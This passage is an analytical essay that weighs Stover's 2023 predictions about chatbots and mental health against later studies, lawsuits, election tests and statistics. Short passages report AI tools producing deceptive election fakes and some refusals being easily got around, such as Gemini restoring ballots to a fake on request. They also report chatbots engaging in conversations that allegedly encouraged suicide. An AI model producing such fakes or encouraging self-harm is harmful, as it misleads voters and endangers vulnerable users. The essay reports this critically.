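The study is more useful as evidence of what the coverage later became. Of the 45 articles for which the researchers recorded whether legal action was mentioned, 42 referred to a lawsuit. Only 4 of all 71 articles acknowledged another possible explanation for what had happened. Reporters were by then covering the subject, largely through deaths and court cases. The slow loss of mental effort that Stover described is much harder to turn into a news story because it involves no specific event or lawsuit.

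### Criticism that helps the seller

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, introduced the term "criti-hype" in 2021. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI products that can't do what their makers promise, defines it as criticism that "both needs and feeds" the hype around a technology. When critics assume that a product works as advertised and warn of terrible consequences, they reinforce the seller's claims about its power. The paper gives the example of emotion AI, software meant to detect people's feelings. Warnings about how well it detects feelings could support its makers' claims that it can detect them.

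Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a podcast page introducing Vinsel, admits that criti-hype is something "we're often fond of here at Motherboard". Stover took her account of the Belgian man's death from Motherboard. The admission is a reason to read Motherboard's report with some care, though it doesn't make the report wrong.

Vinsel coined the term before Stover wrote her article, but it is a useful test of her worries. Most of them pass because they don't require a powerful chatbot. Faulty chatbots mislead people with false answers, and people grew attached even to a program as crude as Eliza.

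She does much worse on emotion AI. She writes that it "detects, interprets, and responds to human emotions", that it could further blur the line between people and chatbots, and that it might be especially useful in treating mental illness. She never asks whether a face or a tone of voice reliably shows what someone feels, which is very nearly the mistake the 2024 paper describes. She also repeats, without questioning it, a scenario from the letter in Nature in which a chatbot recommends a video where avatars of the user's friends and family endorse an unhealthy diet.

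Stover's closing quotation, a forecast from Chai, is a harder case. Bareis recommends giving promoters no platform at all, because even criticism brings them the attention they depend on. By that advice, Stover should have cut the forecast. But reporters who followed it strictly could never show readers that a company's forecast had failed.

Criticism is criti-hype if the critic accepts the industry's advertising without checking it, even if the advertising turns out to be true. Some claims that sounded like salesmanship in 2023 have since come true, but a critic who believed them then without checking would have been right by luck.

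Vinsel later complained that critics chase hyped technologies few people use yet and neglect things that are already hurting people, according to the National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is*. Stover begins with people in pain, citing figures on depression and suicide, and chatbots already had a mass audience when she wrote. But the rise in mental illness she describes began long before ChatGPT, and her strongest evidence about its causes concerned social media. Vinsel's advice would probably have led her to write about social media instead.

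## The harms she expected from reliance on chatbots

Stover worries that chatbots could weaken independent thought and the ability to tell what is true, that lonely users could become attached to a program, and that people in crisis could receive dangerous replies. She doesn't clearly separate these harms, but they work differently, so evidence for one is not evidence for the others. The word "crazy" in her title covers all of them, though a doctor would recognise mental illness at most in the cases of loneliness and crisis.

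### Thinking and writing

Stover began with the philosopher Robert Hanna, who compared handing thinking and writing to a chatbot with taking drugs to be happy instead of earning happiness by doing hard things. She added that refusing to think could cause cognitive impairment, and that people who never had to acquire knowledge or express a thought might find it impossible to understand one another. Her argument ended with Jaron Lanier's fear that people would become unintelligible to one another and lack the understanding and self-interest they need to survive.

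She cites no research for that step. The nearest thing to evidence is a story from Chris Murphy, a US senator whose bill would have stopped social media companies from using algorithms to push content at teenagers. Murphy met a group of teenagers who defended the algorithms and saw no value in looking for things themselves. The story concerns TikTok and YouTube rather than chatbots, and teenagers who are content with recommendations may still be able to think.

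The best-known later study is *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, which Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab posted in June 2025. They had 54 people write short essays in three sessions. A third used ChatGPT, a third used a search engine and a third used neither. Scalp electrodes recorded how closely activity in different parts of the brain moved together, and this coordination was weakest among the ChatGPT users. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users couldn't correctly quote a line from the essay they had just finished, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups.

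People naturally remember less of a text they didn't write, and weaker brain activity during an easier task isn't damage. A fourth session matters more for Stover's argument. In it, nine of the ChatGPT users had to write without help, and their brain links were weaker than those of people who had written unaided from the start. But the unaided writers had already practised three times, which alone could explain the gap. Milan Stankovic and colleagues also criticised the small sample and the way the MIT team had analysed and reported the recordings.

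A larger experiment in Turkey supports Stover better. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave some of nearly a thousand high-school students access to GPT-4, the model then behind the paid version of ChatGPT, while they practised mathematics. Students with an ordinary chat version scored 48 percent higher on the practice problems than students without it. On an exam taken without the chatbot, they scored 17 percent lower than students who had never had access. A second version, which gave hints that teachers had helped write, largely removed the harm. Students can evidently learn less when they rely on a chatbot, though this depends a good deal on whether it gives them the answer.

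Researchers at Stanford reached a similar view after reviewing 1,686 papers on AI in education, Education Week reported in November 2026. Only 52 of them could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work, but neither use helped consistently. Failing to learn something is also different from losing an ability. Stover was writing about "future humans", and an experiment lasting a few months can't test a prediction about them.

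The weakest step seems to be the one to Lanier's fear that people will become unintelligible to each other. If millions of people let the same few chatbots write for them, their writing should become more alike. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found this in a 2024 experiment with short stories. Readers judged stories written with AI-generated ideas to be better on average, but those stories also resembled one another more. This similarity may be a loss, but it hardly stops people from understanding each other. Lanier's fear would make more sense if chatbots began to give each user different answers.

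### Telling fact from fiction

Stover fears that AI could make it impossible for a divided country to sort fact from fiction, which she says could prove "maddening. Literally." She offers no evidence that this would cause mental illness, and people can be badly misinformed and furious with their neighbours without being ill. She also expects chatbots' answers to crowd out the human-made information that developers used to train them.

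Stover interviewed Lawrence Norden, an elections expert at the Brennan Center for Justice in New York, for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How to protect elections and democracy in a critical year* (2024). The summary describes a conversation about ballots, counting and why a false result would be so hard to produce. It doesn't mention AI, though the interview seems an obvious place to pursue this fear. By then, 99 percent of polling places had paper printouts of each electronic vote, which officials could use in an audit or a full recount. Norden wasn't responding to Stover's worry there, but paper records address part of it, because officials can recount them without judging whether a video looks real. A recount wouldn't help with a fake video of someone stuffing a ballot box.

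Norden spoke directly about AI in August 2026, in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026). He and his colleagues had posed as people sympathetic to election conspiracy theories and presented the theories to popular chatbots. Norden had feared that programs that tend to flatter would agree with a persistent questioner. Instead, they disputed every theory, even under repeated questioning, often while praising the questioner's patriotism. The result surprised him, and Stover's article gives no reason to expect it either.

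The details were less reliable, and half of all responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a case in which Claude correctly rejected the idea that a single bribed worker could rig an election but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires. Norden said many of the broken links pointed to government pages that the Trump administration had taken down. The chatbots aren't to blame for the removals, but users still can't check answers that cite those pages.

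Chatbots may be able to undo false beliefs. In a 2024 experiment with about 2,200 Americans, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had a chatbot argue with people about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. The chatbot argued against the conspiracy theories because the researchers had instructed it to, and someone else could instruct it to promote them.

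Stover's fear of fake pictures and videos has held up much better. Norden's team asked chatbots to write a hundred prompts for deceptive election material. Most refused, but Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, wrote all of them. Every tool the team then tried produced some convincing fakes, including a person pushing a stack of mail ballots into a drop box and a government memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. Some refusals were easy to get around. When Runway's video tool replaced the ballots in one scene with ordinary mail, Google's Gemini put the ballots back on request.

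The team also showed the fakes to chatbots and asked whether they were authentic. Most got it wrong, even about images they had made themselves, and some credited the pictures to real photographers. This is worse than the lack of reliable detectors that Stover described in 2023, because a chatbot that calls a fake authentic gives people a new reason to believe it.

Since 2 August 2026, a California law has required companies to put hidden labels in the images their tools generate and to offer free detection tools. Gemini began checking for these labels and improved. *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that most chatbots didn't check. The law also doesn't require companies to make their labels readable by other companies' tools. When the team repeated its image tests in October, ChatGPT consistently produced cartoons instead of realistic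 fakes. But Gemini had dropped its visible watermark, and Meta's AI made a fake executive order that it had refused to make in April.

Two incidents that autumn resemble the crowding out that Stover predicted. OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and had tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets, some of which published them. Then, on 20 October, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* links the video to Russia and reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its falsehoods.

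Yet examples like these show little about how many people change their minds. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) reviewed the evidence from 2024 and concluded that the large effects people had predicted for that year's elections didn't happen, and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. It covers election outcomes, so people might still have become more confused without voting differently. But nothing from 2024 or 2026 comes close to justifying the word "impossible".

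### Attachment and loneliness

Stover relies on a 2022 study by Tianling Xie and Iryna Pentina for the claim that lonely people may grow attached to chatbots. They interviewed 14 users of Replika, an app that lets people design a companion to talk to, and concluded that distressed people who lack human company can become attached to a chatbot if they feel it gives them emotional support, encouragement and security. They thought this attachment could be useful in therapy but could also cause addiction and harm real relationships.

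Interviews are a good way to learn how such an attachment feels and how it might form, but interviews with fourteen people who already used the app can't show how common the attachment is, or whether those people would have been less lonely without the app. Stover reports the study fairly, including both benefits and risks. But she introduces it by saying that many observers call chatbots "addictive", which makes the evidence sound firmer than it is.

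Later events left little doubt that some users become attached to chatbots. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model in August 2025, some users said they had lost a friend, and so many protested that the company restored the model for paying customers within days. GPT-4o was a general-purpose model that OpenAI hadn't sold as a companion. That October, the company estimated that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. With more than 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people.

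It is much harder to establish whether attachment makes people lonelier. In a four-week trial published in March 2025, researchers at OpenAI and MIT randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text or with one of two voices, and to have personal conversations, impersonal ones or whatever conversations they liked. On average, participants were slightly less lonely by the end of the trial but also socialised slightly less. Those who used the chatbot most were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable than the others.

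The finding about heavy users fits Stover's fear, but the trial didn't randomly assign how long people used the chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned the kind of chatbot, and participants decided how long to use it beyond a few minutes a day. Lonely people may simply have talked to it more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so the small average fall in loneliness might have happened anyway.

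Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School included comparison groups, and found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. They measured the effect over a week at most. A companion could relieve loneliness now and still leave someone isolated a year later, and a trial would have to run for much longer to test for both.

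### Dangerous replies

Pierre, the Belgian man in Stover's article, was depressed and anxious about climate change before he turned to the Chai app. The chatbot character he talked to was called Eliza, like Weizenbaum's program. Their conversations became increasingly disturbing and came to include suicide. His wife believes that he would still be alive without Eliza's encouragement. She knew him, but he was already unwell, and nobody can know what he would have done otherwise.

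Similar cases have since gone to court. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which offers chatbot characters, over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the case to go ahead, and in January 2026 Character.AI and its co-defendant, Google, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI. Seven more suits against OpenAI followed that November, four over suicides and three over breakdowns.

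The Raines' complaint quotes months of their son's conversations with ChatGPT and alleges that it discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had thought about suicide long before he used it. Both accounts could be true, and a settlement doesn't establish who was right. But saved conversations are much better evidence than a newspaper's account of a widow's belief.

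In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. They are therefore most likely to fail people like Pierre, who return to the same chatbot for weeks. A safety test with one alarming question and one answer would not detect this problem.

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That is again about 1.2 million people. The figure alarmed many readers, but it doesn't measure harm done by the chatbot. The official statistics in Stover's article include 3.5 million American adults who planned a suicide in 2021, or about 1.4 percent of all adults. If the same ChatGPT users showed these signs every week, the yearly share would be 0.15 percent. If they were different people each week, it would be

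52 × 0.15 percent ≈ 7.8 percent

The American figure lies between the two, so OpenAI's estimate can't show whether its users are at more risk than other people. But it does imply that there will always be suicidal people using a product this popular, whatever its makers designed it for.

Bethanie Maples and colleagues at Stanford surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 30 of them reported that it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The students had chosen to use the app and were judging its effect themselves, so their reports are no better proof of benefit than the lawsuits are of harm. Still, counting only deaths would give a one-sided picture.

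OpenAI also reported that month that 0.07 percent of weekly users, or roughly 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Those symptoms are the most literal reading of the question in Stover's title, but her article doesn't discuss them. She writes about attachment, depression and suicide, but not about chatbots agreeing with users' delusions, a possibility the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard had raised in a journal a few weeks earlier.

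Companies and legislators acted mostly after the lawsuits. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters that November. OpenAI said that in its own tests, its updated model gave suitable replies in 91 percent of conversations about suicide, up from 77 percent. It had picked hard cases on purpose, so 9 percent isn't the failure rate in ordinary use.

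Since November 2025, New York has required companies that offer AI companions to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. A similar California law took effect in January 2026. It also requires companies to remind minors at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine, and it lets people who are harmed sue. Companies' first yearly reports to California on how often they refer users to crisis services aren't due until July 2027, so at the end of 2026 there were no public figures that might show how well companies were following the rules.

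### The national statistics

Stover cites a rise of about 36 percent in United States suicide rates between 2000 and 2021, and notes that more than 20 percent of adolescents had a major depressive episode in 2021. In her abstract she calls depression, suicide, anxiety and mental illness "epidemic". The figures end before ChatGPT came out, so they can't show that chatbots harmed anyone. They do show that many people were vulnerable when chatbots arrived, which is a good reason to be careful.

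Stover's figures have mostly fallen since then, so a prediction that chatbots would push them higher would so far have been wrong. The government survey she cites put the share of adolescents with a major depressive episode at 15.4 percent in 2024. The suicide rate was 14.1 per 100,000 people in 2021, 14.2 in 2022 and about 13.7 in 2024.

The improvement doesn't show that chatbots are harmless either. Adolescents were probably recovering from the pandemic, and national totals can't reveal the effect of a small new cause. About 49,000 Americans die by suicide each year. If chatbots caused 100 of those deaths, it would be a scandal, but those deaths would make up only 0.2 percent of the total, far fewer than the increase of about 1,300 between 2021 and 2022.

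Stover's argument depends on the older figures. She reasons that online life made people ill, and that chatbots will make them more ill by keeping them online for longer. As evidence of the existing harm, she cites the US Surgeon General's 2023 advisory, which reported that adolescents aged 12 to 15 who spent more than three hours a day on social media had double the risk of poor mental health. Researchers dispute how much of this link is causal. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media were a major cause of the rise in adolescent mental illness. Candice Odgers, who studies adolescents' mental health, replied in *Nature* that the evidence didn't support this and that young people who already have problems may use social media more.

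Both sides have respectable evidence. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents in 2019 and found that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4 percent of the variation in their well-being. That could still hide serious harm to a few. Luca Braghieri and colleagues compared American colleges that Facebook reached at different times and found that students' mental health got worse after it arrived. This is stronger evidence of a cause, although it concerns college students and the Facebook of the mid-2000s.

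The suicide figures fit the social media explanation less well than the figures on adolescents do. The suicide rate was already rising in the early 2000s, before Facebook existed, and most Americans who die by suicide are well past their teens. The headline of a CNN report that Stover cites says the 2021 increase reversed two years of decline. She gives only the overall rise from 2000 to 2021, which makes the increase look steady.
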